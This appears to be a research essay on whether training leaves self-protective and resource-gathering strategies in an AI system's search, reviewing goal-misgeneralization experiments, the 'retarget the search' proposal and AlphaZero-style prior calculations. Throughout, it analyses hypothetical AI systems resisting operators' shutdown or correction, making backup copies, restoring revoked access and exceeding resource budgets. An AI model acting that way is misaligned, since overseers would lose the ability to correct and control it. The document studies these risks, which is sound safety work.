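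Ngo and colleagues describe planning systems that use one learned model to predict the results of actions and a learned reward model to score them. They point out that if the reward model is biased, better predictions can make the behaviour worse, because the system pursues the wrong thing more competently. A reward model trained where resources always preceded success could plausibly acquire a bias towards resources. Their main argument does not depend on such a bias, however. It treats gathering resources and avoiding shutdown as ways to pursue misaligned goals, so the system could re-derive them as subgoals.

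### One training goal or many

Shah questioned whether training would store general strategies. If a trained system's search only ever serves one goal, gradient descent would be expected to fill it with heuristics specific to that goal, since these are usually more efficient. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine. Its heuristics for judging who is likely to win make its search much faster, but they would be useless if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible.

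Wentworth replied that the search also has to solve subproblems with many different goals, so it needs heuristics that work for all of them. This point about recursion partly persuaded Shah.

Even if Shah is right about most heuristics, some that are stored for one goal will happen to suit others. Ngo and colleagues note that AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, came to represent several concepts that human players use, including king safety. A safe king helps a player win, but it would also help a player who only wanted to keep their pawns, because checkmate ends the game.

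Training on one goal could also make a stored strategy less sensitive to the goal. If the goal input never changes, a heuristic that ignores it scores just as well as one that uses it. With many training goals, ignoring the input lowers the score if the strategy is wrong for some of them. Suppose an agent trains on long projects, where obtaining extra storage helps, and on short errands, where it wastes time. Training then favours a rule that checks the type of task before asking for storage. So variety in the training goals makes a stored strategy more likely to be general, but also favours storing the exceptions. Training would teach an exception for deferential goals only if it included some, or included goals similar enough for the exception to generalise.

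### Training signals for resources and for self-protection

Training may reward gathering resources and staying in operation very differently, though the argument so far has treated them as examples of the same thing. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that training selects for a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. Training would therefore not favour a tendency for being useful if the tendency never affected behaviour during training.

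A programming agent may finish more tasks if it gathers resources, such as by downloading the documentation, asking for access to a database, keeping copies of its files and running tests on several processors at once. Over thousands of tasks, training could strengthen whatever leads the search to consider these steps early.

Training would also weaken a tendency to take resources when they don't help, much as too large a penalty for thirst kept the simulated agents from eating. Some researchers expect training to produce systems that aim directly at high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Such a system would gather resources only when it expected them to improve its score, so it wouldn't need a stored preference for having them.

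Training can strengthen resistance to operators only if someone tries to stop or change the agent during a task and the agent is able to do something about it. The agent must then resist, perhaps by chance at first, and score higher as a result. Whether a run that ends early meets these conditions depends on what ended it and what the agent could have done.

| Event during a training task | Can the agent prevent it? | Behaviour that scores better |
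|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit ends the run | No | Finishing sooner |
| The agent has a fixed budget for computing | No, but it controls its spending | Spending less, or using the budget where it helps most |
| The agent's own command crashes the machine | Yes | Avoiding such commands and saving work often |
| An operator stops the run from outside | No | Having useful work finished by then |
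| An operator stops the run, and the agent can block this and finish the task | Yes | Blocking the operator, if only the finished task counts |
| The same, but the score penalises blocking | Yes | Allowing the stop, if the penalty is large enough |

Time limits and budgets do not teach an agent to resist people, and they can discourage it from gathering resources when that takes too long. But if the agent can get around a budget, training may reward it for obtaining more than its operators allowed. Only the fifth case in the table directly rewards resisting correction, and it requires both a stop that the agent can block and a score that ignores how the agent finished the task. Developers who check for such cases could remove them or penalise the blocking.

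In the earlier formula, p may be close to zero for the problem of how to stop an operator, even if it is large for the problem of obtaining resources. The difference c − l is probably small as well, at least for the conclusion that a shutdown would prevent the agent from finishing. Training is therefore much less likely to directly store resistance to operators than to store resource gathering.

Self-protection could still develop indirectly, from learning to avoid crashes. An agent might store a narrow routine, such as restarting a program when it fails, which would do nothing about an operator's decision to retrain the agent. It might also store a value estimate that rates any state highly if the run can continue from it. Accidents alone would be enough to train this estimate, but it would also apply whenever the agent's world model predicted that an operator was about to end the run. Whether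 training produces the routine or the estimate depends on how many kinds of interruption it includes and how similar they are.

A stored tendency to keep resources could also lead an AI system to resist correction. Correcting a system often involves taking something away, such as its access to a server or its permission to run certain programs. An agent that has spent thousands of tasks renewing expired passwords and recovering lost connections may try to restore its access after an operator deliberately revokes it, even if no one tried to shut it down in training.

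## Experiments on means that trained agents learned to pursue

Researchers have trained three small agents, one that gathers keys, one that picks up shields, and one that walks in loops to gain computing time. They then changed each agent's situation so that it had less need for the keys, shields or computing time, and checked whether its behaviour changed. The three agents responded quite differently from one another.

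### Keys that open nothing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describes the agent mentioned earlier that kept collecting keys it could not use. The agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. It picked up any key it reached, and reaching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. Only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The agent was a neural network with no memory of earlier moves, and it trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes.

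For the test, Langosco and colleagues built mazes with twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing so, leaving chests unopened.

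Keys are a resource, and the agent pursued them largely regardless of need. Its inventory was on the screen, which gave it some of the information required to tell whether it needed more keys, but checking the inventory would hardly ever have changed the best move in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent also found key collecting easier to learn because it gives more frequent signs of success than opening chests. Rewards for intermediate steps helped the short-sighted agents in the optimal-reward experiments for a similar reason.

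*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a weaker attraction to keys in a language-model agent, which picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs.

The training method gives the maze agent two outputs. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic predicts future reward, and training uses these predictions to adjust the actor. After training, only the actor affects what the agent does, so the habit of collecting keys must be in the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic can learn a different preference from the actor. In a game called CoinRun, they trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The critic came to rate positions at the wall highly, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases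 in which it got that far. A single training run had stored one preference in the value estimate and another in the tendency to act, so checking only one of them could miss a strategy stored in the other.

### Shields without monsters

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested a means of protection, shields, in a game on a 14-by-14 grid. The game started with an agent, five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earned a point for each apple. If a monster caught the agent without a shield, the agent lost a point. If the agent was carrying a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. Shields earned no points, so the best policy was to focus on shields while monsters remained and on apples once the monsters were gone.

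The researchers trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a grid without them. In the 200-step tests, trained agents often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields afterwards and ended up with fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. They adapted partly to the change, and their behaviour fell between the best policy and always preferring shields to apples. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random. These results are averages over eight training runs for each episode length.

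Shield collecting therefore depended on need in all these agents, but only partly in those trained on short episodes. The agents had the same reward and the same kind of grid, but their training differed in how often it included situations in which shields were useless.

Of the three means, shields come closest to self-protection. But the monsters only took away points and did not switch the agent off or change its parameters, so the experiment is about avoiding losses and offers only indirect evidence about whether an agent would resist its operators.

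How many such situations training needs is partly a mathematical question. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider training that stops once an agent's average score is within some margin ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can be costly. If

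α ≤ ε

then some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere is good enough to pass. Take invented figures of 1% for α and 2% for ε. An agent that scored nothing at all on those levels would lose at most 0.01 on average, which is inside the margin.

The proof shows that training could accept such an agent, but not that it will produce one. In practice, Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent was far more likely to go for the coin after they placed it at random in only 2% of the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend steering training towards levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, because these levels expose a wrong goal. The existing methods that do this were more robust in their experiments but still sometimes failed.

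Further learning can also add a missing condition, though perhaps late. Shah and colleagues followed an agent that earned points by chopping down trees and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster was always an improvement. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly everything and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to spare trees when few remained. In versions where trees could not regrow on a bare grid, they died out for good. The agent was rewarded for chopping itself, so this is not a case of a stored means. But a system that kept learning after its goal changed could similarly do damage before training corrected it.

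### Walking in loops to gain time

The third agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of 1.29 million parameters that carries information from one move to the next, so its plan can keep improving while it moves. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step and gained 1 point for each box it placed and 10 for finishing the level.

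Sometimes the agent walked in a loop and came back to the same square without touching a box. This lowered its score and left the puzzle unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training had favoured the loops because they gave the network time to improve its plan before making a push it could not undo. They recorded 13,702 loops on levels of medium difficulty, and most began within the first five steps.

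To test the idea, the researchers gave the network time in another way, using "thinking steps" in which it receives the same picture again and its chosen move has no effect. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a loop, the researchers replaced the loop with an equal number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, the length of a typical solution to the easier levels it had trained on.

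The researchers also trained new versions of the agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the agents stood still more and walked in fewer loops, while the total number of steps spent on the two combined stayed roughly constant. The agents had apparently learned to gain time in whichever available way carried the smallest penalty.

The network's plan, which the researchers could read from its internal activity, improved about 60% faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them. Giving the agent six extra thinking steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points, partly because it no longer pushed the first box too early.

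Computing time helps with almost any goal that requires thought, so this is the closest of the three to a convergent instrumental strategy. It also depends the most on whether the agent needs the time, since most of the early loops disappear when the agent gets that time without looping. The match is imperfect because some of the remaining loops may be accidents, and the agent also circles until time runs out after it has made a level unsolvable, when more thinking could not help.

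The experiments don't show that the network works out from its goal that it should wait. Taufeeque and colleagues found no mechanism that compares several plans by their predicted value, although they have low confidence in this negative finding. A rule such as "keep walking while the plan is unsettled" would explain most of the results, and training could have stored that rule together with its condition. Because the condition is about the state of the plan, the rule would fit any goal for which a better plan is worth a short delay. It would be a mistake if the goal were to make the first push as quickly as possible, regardless of whether the level was ever finished.

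A stored strategy can thus adjust to how much the system needs something and still ignore the system's goal. The thinking steps changed only the need. An AI system that stops asking for more storage once it has plenty would pass this kind of test, but passing would not show how it behaves when its goal makes extra storage undesirable.

### Attempts to change the goal

All three experiments kept the reward fixed and changed something else. None of the agents had a goal input that researchers could edit, and the agents in the first two experiments may not contain any search. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimization, and Shah and colleagues attribute goals to a system from its behaviour, whether or not it represents them internally. A network that had only learned to walk towards keys would produce the same results. The experiments are good evidence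 that training can make an agent pursue a means competently when it no longer helps, but they do not show whether training would store that pursuit in a search that serves many goals.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, changed the goal by retraining. Their agents first learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most then trained for another 3 million steps with a different object as the target. The researchers tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first.

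The agents kept some preferences from the first stage, even for colours or shapes that the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so the order of training could considerably affect their final preferences. The survival of old preferences is notable because retraining can alter every parameter in the network, whereas editing a goal input alters none. However, the second-stage mazes for these agents contained only the new target, so an agent lost no reward if it was still drawn to the old one. The preferences were also for the targets themselves, not for a means of reaching them.

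Language-model agents receive their task as text, so their goal is easy to change. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took moments from recorded runs and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong, leaving the rest of the context unchanged. In one case the new task was to put two cellphones in a safe. The model restated this correctly and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original run. In most settings, models repeated the old action more often as fine-tuning on recorded runs went on. The one model they trained with reinforcement learning also repeated the old action more often after training than before.

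*EVOKE* (2026) describes a similar test with 812 pairs of goals. The two goals in each pair shared a situation and history but called for different actions. The initial policy chose correctly under both goals in only 19.5% of pairs, and in more than half of its errors it chose the action that suited the other goal. Training with altered goals more than doubled the share of pairs it got right.

These studies show that training can tie an action to its context so closely that the agent repeats it even when it does not suit the current goal. However, putting a phone in a drawer is not a convergent means, and the old context may have prompted the action without any search. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) comes closer to testing a means, because its language-model agents had to pursue lower emissions as an instrumental goal and then switch to maximizing profit. The newer models consistently recognized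 the switch, although most models still drifted from the active goal at times. But the agents were given the means in their instructions, so they had not learned it in training.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that changes a reinforcement-learning agent's goal input and measures whether the agent still pursues means that served its earlier goals. Researchers could adapt the keys-and-chests mazes to do this. They would train an agent that receives its goal separately from the picture of the maze, using goals that all require keys or benefit from them, such as opening the red chests or the blue ones. They would then freeze the agent's parameters and give it a goal for which keys are useless or harmful.

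| New goal | If the search re-derives its subgoals | If training has stored key collecting in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Open the green chests | Collects as many keys as it needs | Collects keys, perhaps too many |
| Reach a lamp in an open corridor | Takes the direct route | May make detours for keys |
| Reach the lamp without touching a key | Avoids keys | May still approach keys, or avoid them only after longer computation |

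The agent might fail because it had not learned what the new goal input meant. To rule this out, the researchers could first test agents on the same goal in mazes without keys, and use only those that succeed. They would also need a second group of agents whose training included goals for which keys were useless. If both groups make the same detours, the cause is probably something other than the original training goals, such as poor navigation.

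The agent would have to contain a search, because otherwise the experiment would be no better a test of the hypothesis than the original was. One option is to build the search by hand and train only the proposals and value estimates. The researchers would then know where the goal enters and could replace each trained part separately. The Sokoban work suggests also measuring what happens when the agent gets extra thinking steps after the change of goal. If the detours become rarer, the search is probably correcting a stored estimate or proposal once it has time to compute the consequences. If they continue however long the agent thinks, the tendency may be limiting which plans it considers.

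Researchers could make keys useless for none of the training goals, then for 1% and for 10%, to see how much exposure to such goals is needed to stop the detours. Some of these goals should closely resemble the remaining ones. Liu and colleagues tried to make their models more sensitive to the task by contrasting each task with a replacement. Similar replacements improved performance on new kinds of task, while random ones performed about as well as ordinary training.

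The shield game could be changed to resemble correction more closely. Being caught by a monster would lower the agent's score under every training goal, but the new goal would award points for being caught without a shield. The agent's best strategy would then be to leave the shields alone and wait. Suppose it had shown that it understood the new goal in a grid without shields. If it still picked up a shield before being caught when shields were available, it would be pursuing a means of protection after the goals that made it useful had been replaced.

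## What retargeting a search replaces and what it leaves in place

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best way to predict whether a stored strategy would survive a change of goal is to look at what the change alters inside the system. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed editing the system's goal directly, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would do this with interpretability tools, which let researchers read what a network represents internally. People who design elaborate schemes for training safe AI systems often say the schemes would work much better with good interpretability tools, and Wentworth argued that tools that good would let engineers skip the schemes.

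### The proposal

The proposal makes two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world arrive at much the same concepts. If it holds, a capable AI system will have an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction). The second is that training produces a general-purpose search. Engineers would then find the concept and the search, and set the search's goal input to the concept.

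Wentworth thought engineers would probably have to build the target from several of the system's own concepts, because no single one would match it. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". Engineers might also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming. He thought the method was too fragile for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

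He still thought the main benefit of retargeting was that it "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", which is that a trained system may pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. The problem of choosing a good goal, known as outer alignment, would remain unsolved.

Retargeting is the last step of Wentworth's research plan in both *The Plan* (2023) and *The Plan* (2025). In those years he worked mostly on natural abstraction, which he considers the obstacle most likely to delay any workable plan.

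### The exchange with Shah

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah called retargeting an interesting baseline but preferred more elaborate schemes such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other in front of a judge. These schemes don't require the system to contain a search, and they still offer some protection when interpretability tools are poor. Engineers could not retarget a search with tools that only show which neurons are active, but a debater could use that evidence to warn the judge that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens.

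Shah also doubted that changing the goal would be enough. In A\*, the heuristic estimates the distance to a particular goal, so an engineer who changes the goal must also change the heuristic. Shah saw no clear way to do this in a powerful system, whose heuristics would presumably be far more specialised than today's. Wentworth answered that a system could use problem relaxation and stored heuristics that suit many goals, including convergent subgoals. This deals with Shah's difficulty, but heuristics that suit nearly every goal could also cause the trouble with stored strategies, because an engineer who changes the goal has no need to replace them and so leaves them in place.

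To find out where they disagreed, Shah described two architectures. In one, the search is a subroutine. The rest of the system generates useful subgoals, turns each into a problem with a suitable heuristic, passes it to the search, and carries out the resulting plan. In the other, the whole system is one search. Its parameters hold a simplified set of world states, a set of broad actions, a way of predicting what the actions do, and a goal function. It searches for a plan from the current state and takes the plan's first action.

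Shah expected training to store goal-specific heuristics in a system that consists of a single search. If the search is instead a subroutine, it can take any goal, but most of the safety work then concerns the part of the system that chooses the subgoals. Engineers could extract the subroutine and use it alone. They would then have to tune its heuristics by hand, unless they happened to extract the part that designs heuristics as well.

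Wentworth had roughly the subroutine in mind, with some changes. The search would do much of the work of forming subgoals as it called itself on subproblems. The heuristics would come either from the search itself or from a standard library of general-purpose ones.

Shah then asked what exactly engineers would edit. Something in such a system decides from moment to moment what to search for next. If engineers could replace that part with a fixed goal without crippling the system, he asked, why hadn't gradient descent already done so, with reward as the goal? Wentworth replied that engineers would retarget only the outermost call, and that the inner calls would still receive whatever subproblems came up. This partly persuaded Shah, who saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail in such a system, although he wasn't clear where its concepts would be.

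On this picture, retargeting changes one input in one call to the search. It doesn't change the library of heuristics learned in training, which every call uses.

### Whether people could be retargeted

The two also disagreed about whether someone able to read and edit an adult's brain could easily retarget that person. Shah doubted it, but Wentworth thought it would basically work. As evidence that people can have a search that accepts new targets, he pointed to one person's job, which had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. But he added that "most people mostly just operate out of cache" and seldom use the search. He expected a person with a hardwired target to pursue it single-mindedly. Whether they would depends on what happens to the cache, because the edit does not empty it.

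A sceptical commenter on *The Plan* argued that a person's values are spread over habits, drives and principles. A small edit might therefore get someone to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, the commenter argued, but over longer periods the rest of the mind would take over again. The commenter went further than the hypothesis about stored strategies by denying that a mind has any single place where an ultimate goal could be written.

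Another commenter replied that people can plan for goals they do not have, and that these plans are not much worse than the ones they make for themselves. Over short periods, the ability to plan seems largely independent of the planner's goals. This also counts somewhat against people having strong stored strategies. For example, someone who values their job can easily work out the quickest way to get fired. However, they don't carry out the plan, and a retargeted system would have to.

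The sceptic then imagined a person alone on a well-supplied island for 50 years, edited to work on one hard problem in number theory. This person would eventually wonder why they were working on it. An edit that stopped them from asking would probably damage the open-ended curiosity they need to solve the problem. After a few hours' thought, the sceptic became somewhat more optimistic about retargeting people towards well-defined research problems, but still had no method that seemed likely to work.

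### World model, search and targeting process

Daniel C (2024), in *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, divides an AI system into a world model, a general-purpose search, and a targeting process that turns variables in the world model into the search's goal, which helps to locate what the edit misses. He argues that a powerful system needs such a search because it keeps learning new causal facts. Any of these may reveal a new means to its ends, so it must be able to plan for goals it has never had before. If the system has a single fixed goal, the targeting process returns that goal every time. He agrees with Wentworth that controlling the search's goal would sidestep the inner alignment problem.

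Training could leave something about shutdown in any of the three parts.

| Part | What it might contain | After engineers edit the goal input |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A prediction that a system that is offline finishes no work | Stays, and is still true |
| Search | A tendency to propose a backup copy before any interruption | Stays |
| Targeting process | A rule that makes staying in operation part of the goal | Has no effect, if the edit overrides the rule permanently |

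The prediction in the world model is harmless by itself, and a deferential system needs it to understand what a shutdown does. If the targeting process keeps running, it may restore the old goal the next time it updates the goal input, so engineers would have to replace the process as well as its latest output.

Daniel C, writing about design, notes that the targeting process is entangled with the other two parts. For example, a goal that must keep its meaning as the system's concepts change may need a world model with several levels of abstraction. In a trained network, the parts might also be mixed together, with no clean boundary around the goal.

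One commenter on Wentworth's proposal pointed out that it would also work for systems with a hand-written search. Engineers would look through the concepts in the world model and set the value of each to high, low or neutral. This could change more than replacing a single goal input would, because engineers could set "staying in operation" to neutral while raising the value of accepting correction. But it would still leave in place any tendency in the search to propose backup copies.

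### The argument in numbered premises

The case against relying on retargeting alone has five premises:

1. The system's general-purpose search holds stored strategies.
2. Some of them favour self-protection, such as staying in operation or keeping access to resources.
3. The network keeps them apart from the goal input.
4. Retargeting edits only the goal input.
5. The stored strategies still sway the plans that the search returns for the new goal.

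Therefore, correction resistance can outlast the change of goal.

Premise 4 is true by definition. Premise 1 is plausible, although the experiments with keys and shields did not establish that the agents had a search. On premise 2, the AI safety researcher Max Harms claims in an interview with Wilbin that virtually every training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. This seems right for resources but doubtful for shutdown, because agents can probably rarely block it during training. Premise 2 is therefore easier to defend if it refers to keeping access than if it refers to resisting operators.

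The argument depends most on premise 5. The other four premises show only that something remains in the network, and a great deal could remain there without doing harm. If the search evaluates its options thoroughly under the new goal, it may reject those that come from the stored strategy. The conclusion would then fail even though the strategy was still there.

The argument also shows that Wentworth's claim about inner alignment is ambiguous. If the inner alignment problem is that the goal represented in the system may differ from the intended one, a successful edit solves it by construction. If the problem is that the system may act for something other than the intended goal, the edit may solve only part of it.

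### Chess engines with a new aim

The Stockfish example came from a commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, who used it to object that retargeted systems would perform badly. With a new aim of having as many pawns as possible, the engine would lose the use of its heuristics for winning. It would also have to recompute its endgame tables, which hold worked-out results for positions with few pieces. Finding equally good heuristics for the new aim would probably take a separate learning process. (Taken literally, the commenter's aim was to maximize the highest number of pawns the player ever has, which is eight before the first move. Finishing with as many pawns as possible makes the point better.)

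The commenter feared that retargeted systems would lose out to systems that kept the goals they were tuned for. One respondent accepted that training favours specialised methods, but argued that specialised systems won't pose most of the danger. A system with general intelligence has to work well on tasks it was not tuned for.

Convergent strategies carry over to most new goals, so the system stays capable. They cause problems only when the new goal reverses an old priority, as in losing chess. There, each player tries to lose all their pieces and must capture whenever possible, and the king can be captured like any other piece.

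According to a University of Vermont course page, chess engines play their first moves from a database of openings, can look up some endgames in another database, and otherwise rely on heuristics to evaluate positions. Suppose an engine's heuristics count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, and add a bonus for a well-protected king. Its programmers then give it the rules of losing chess and change the test for who has won, but leave the heuristics unchanged.

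Early in the game, the engine can either retreat its queen or move it to a square where an enemy pawn must take it and nothing can take back. It looks four moves ahead, and neither choice ends the game within that distance, so it compares the resulting positions by their heuristic scores. Retreating keeps material level and scores 0, while giving up the queen scores −9. The engine retreats, although it must eventually lose the queen to win. Much later, with only two pieces left, it finds a line that loses both within four moves. The new test counts this as a win, which outranks any heuristic score, so the engine plays the line.

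The programmers installed the new aim correctly, and the engine plays for it whenever its search reaches the end of the game. Until then, it plays for the old aim, because its piece values still favor that aim. Changing the sign of those values would help, but someone has to know that they exist and need changing.

The same stored items would cause much less trouble under other aims.

| Stored item | Avoid losing at ordinary chess | Finish with as many pawns as possible | Losing chess |
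|---|---|---|---|
| Piece values | Useful | Partly useful | Misleading |
| Bonus for a safe king | Useful | Useful, because checkmate ends the game | Misleading |
| Opening database | Useful | Partly useful | Misleading |
| Endgame tables | Useful | Need computing again | Need computing again |

Something similar may have happened to a real engine. In *How Can I Create a Variant?*, a discussion on chess.com, a player describes trying the engine Sjaak II on an invented game. Each side's "queen" moved like a king, so it posed little threat, and the only way to win was to bring the king into play early. The player found Sjaak II very easy to beat and thought it was keeping its king safe, as it would with real queens on the board. This is one player's explanation of the engine's moves, so it illustrates the problem but does not prove it.

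### Why deferential goals are the hard case

Engineers who retarget a system to make it safe will often choose a goal that reverses an old priority, as losing chess does. By the rough 90% test for convergent strategies, a stored strategy of self-protection would not suit about one in ten goals chosen at random. But engineers choose a deferential goal precisely because it is an exception, so their choice comes from that 10%. Raising the threshold to 99% would make no difference, because they would then choose from the remaining 1%.

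Some targets conflict with resisting operators more sharply than others. Of those Wentworth listed, corrigibility conflicts with it directly, and the user's intention conflicts with it whenever the user wants the system to stop. Human mimicry is less clear, because people often protect themselves and an accurate imitation might too. Staying in operation could also help a system pursue human values, so resistance in a system with that target might be a subgoal re-derived from it.

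Harms proposes making deference to human control a system's only objective, with no moral values alongside it. He would train models toward this goal by rewarding them for being willing to shut themselves down or give up power, rather than by editing a goal input. If such a system still resisted the people in charge, the goal its developers intended could not be the reason.

Most working systems would probably have a mixed goal, such as finishing the stock report and accepting any correction along the way. Such a system should still save its files and restore dropped connections. A stored strategy of self-protection is right for nearly all interruptions, and wrong only for those that come from the people in charge. Months of good work would therefore be little evidence of how the system will respond to its first real correction. Engineers also couldn't delete every form of self-protection,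 because the system needs some of it to do its job.

A retargeted system might also resist because the new goal is a poor match for what the engineers meant. *The pointer resolution problem* points out that learning systems represent things only as precisely as their training requires, so their concepts of what people care about could be very fuzzy. If training seldom required the system to tell an operator's correction from an intruder's interference, a goal built on its concept of correction might not require it to defer to the operator when it matters. A more precise goal would fix this problem but would not remove a strategy stored in the search.

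### Strategies that depend on the old goal

Premise 3 could be false, because a stored strategy might depend on the goal the system had in training and stop operating once engineers replace that goal. For example, training could have stored either of two rules in the system that manages a company's stock: "before an interruption, consider making a copy" or "before an interruption, if the goal is to finish stock reports, consider making a copy". If the system only ever had that goal in training, both rules would have led to the same behaviour and the same score. After retargeting, only the first rule would still operate.

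When a search calls itself on subgoals, it is more likely to contain a rule that applies whatever the goal is, because a rule that applies only to the overall goal has no effect on subgoals such as finding last month's figures or formatting a table.

Recursion could also reactivate a strategy that does depend on a goal. Suppose training has linked copying files to the subgoal of protecting a draft. After the edit, the outermost call serves a deferential goal, but the system still has reports to write, so it still starts inner calls to protect its drafts, and these trigger copying as before. The strategy stays inactive only if the new goal no longer produces the subgoals that trigger it. This is likely if engineers give the system entirely different work, but unlikely if they want the same work done deferentially.

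A learned value estimator that takes the goal as an input still returns a number when the goal is unfamiliar. That number could be close to what it would have been under the old goal, or it could be more or less arbitrary.

If stored items generally stopped working when the old goal was replaced, the retargeted system would lose the useful ones too and be as weak as the Stockfish objection predicts. A system that remains capable after the edit is probably still using much of what training stored, though self-protection could be among the parts that stopped working. The objection to premise 3 is most convincing for a system that had one narrow goal in training, made little use of recursion and now has unrelated work to do. But such a system is also among the least likely to contain a general-purpose search that engineers could retarget.

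## How strongly a stored tendency can sway a search with a new goal

The fifth premise is that stored strategies still sway the plans a search returns for its new goal. Defenders of retargeting can reply that a search with a deferential goal gives a low score to plans that resist correction, so it should reject them wherever they came from.

In practice, stored items can affect both which plans the search examines and how it rates them. They would have neither effect if the search examined every plan and scored each one exactly.

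Suppose the system that manages a company's stock now has a deferential goal, and engineers announce a correction. A stored item that only orders the options might put copying files first and accepting the correction fourth, but the search will still find that accepting is better if it has time to evaluate four options. If a stored item discards the option of accepting, more time won't help. A stored value estimate may let the search evaluate accepting but rate the resulting state as poor, so the search rejects the correction after what looks like a fair comparison.

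### How AlphaZero chooses what to examine

AlphaZero's search is a useful test case because its formula keeps the stored tendency separate from the results of the search. For each position, a neural network supplies a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) compares the probabilities to a first glance at the board. The search then runs many simulations. Each one follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. At every step, the simulation takes the action with the largest value of

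Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have taken this action. P, the prior, is the probability the network gives the action. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, and n is the number that took this action from it. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. When the simulations run out, the program normally plays the action it has visited most, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains.

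If engineers gave such a system a new goal and scored results by it, Q would change. P would stay as training left it.

In an illustrative example, the system can resist a correction or accept it. Under the new goal, resisting is worth 0.6 and accepting is worth 1.0, and every simulation returns exactly these values. The constant c is 1. Untried actions have a Q of 0, the starting value that *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) uses for Chinese chess. Training has left a prior of 0.99 on resisting and 0.01 on accepting. Both actions score 0 at the very start, and the search breaks the tie in favour of the larger prior. It then goes on resisting until

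0.01 · √N > 0.6 + 0.99 · √N / (1 + N)

which first happens when N reaches 3,796. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, it happens at 53.

| Prior on accepting | Simulations before the search first tries accepting | Simulations before accepting has the most visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 107 |
| 0.01 | 3,796 | 7,593 |
| 0.001 | About 362,000 | About 724,000 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

When the prior P is small, the program runs roughly (0.6 / P)² simulations before it first tries accepting, so dividing the prior by ten multiplies the delay by about a hundred. The last column is about twice as large because the program plays the most visited action, and accepting must first match the number of visits resisting has already received. A program that played the action with the highest average would choose accepting after trying it once.

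The delay also depends on how much resisting is worth under the new goal. If resisting were worth 0.1 instead of 0.6, a prior of 0.01 would delay the search from trying accepting for 260 simulations. If resisting were worth −0.5, the search would try accepting after a single simulation, because even an untried action would look better. A stored tendency can therefore delay the search longer under a goal that only mildly prefers accepting than under one that heavily penalises resisting.

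The starting value of untried actions also matters. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on AlphaZero's method, starts untried moves in the current position at the value of a guaranteed win during training. In practice, its search therefore evaluates each of those moves at least once. With a starting value of 1.0 in the example, the search would try accepting after four simulations. Trying every move takes little computation when there are thirty legal moves, but the setting doesn't help a system that writes its own plans, because it has too many possible plans to try each one.

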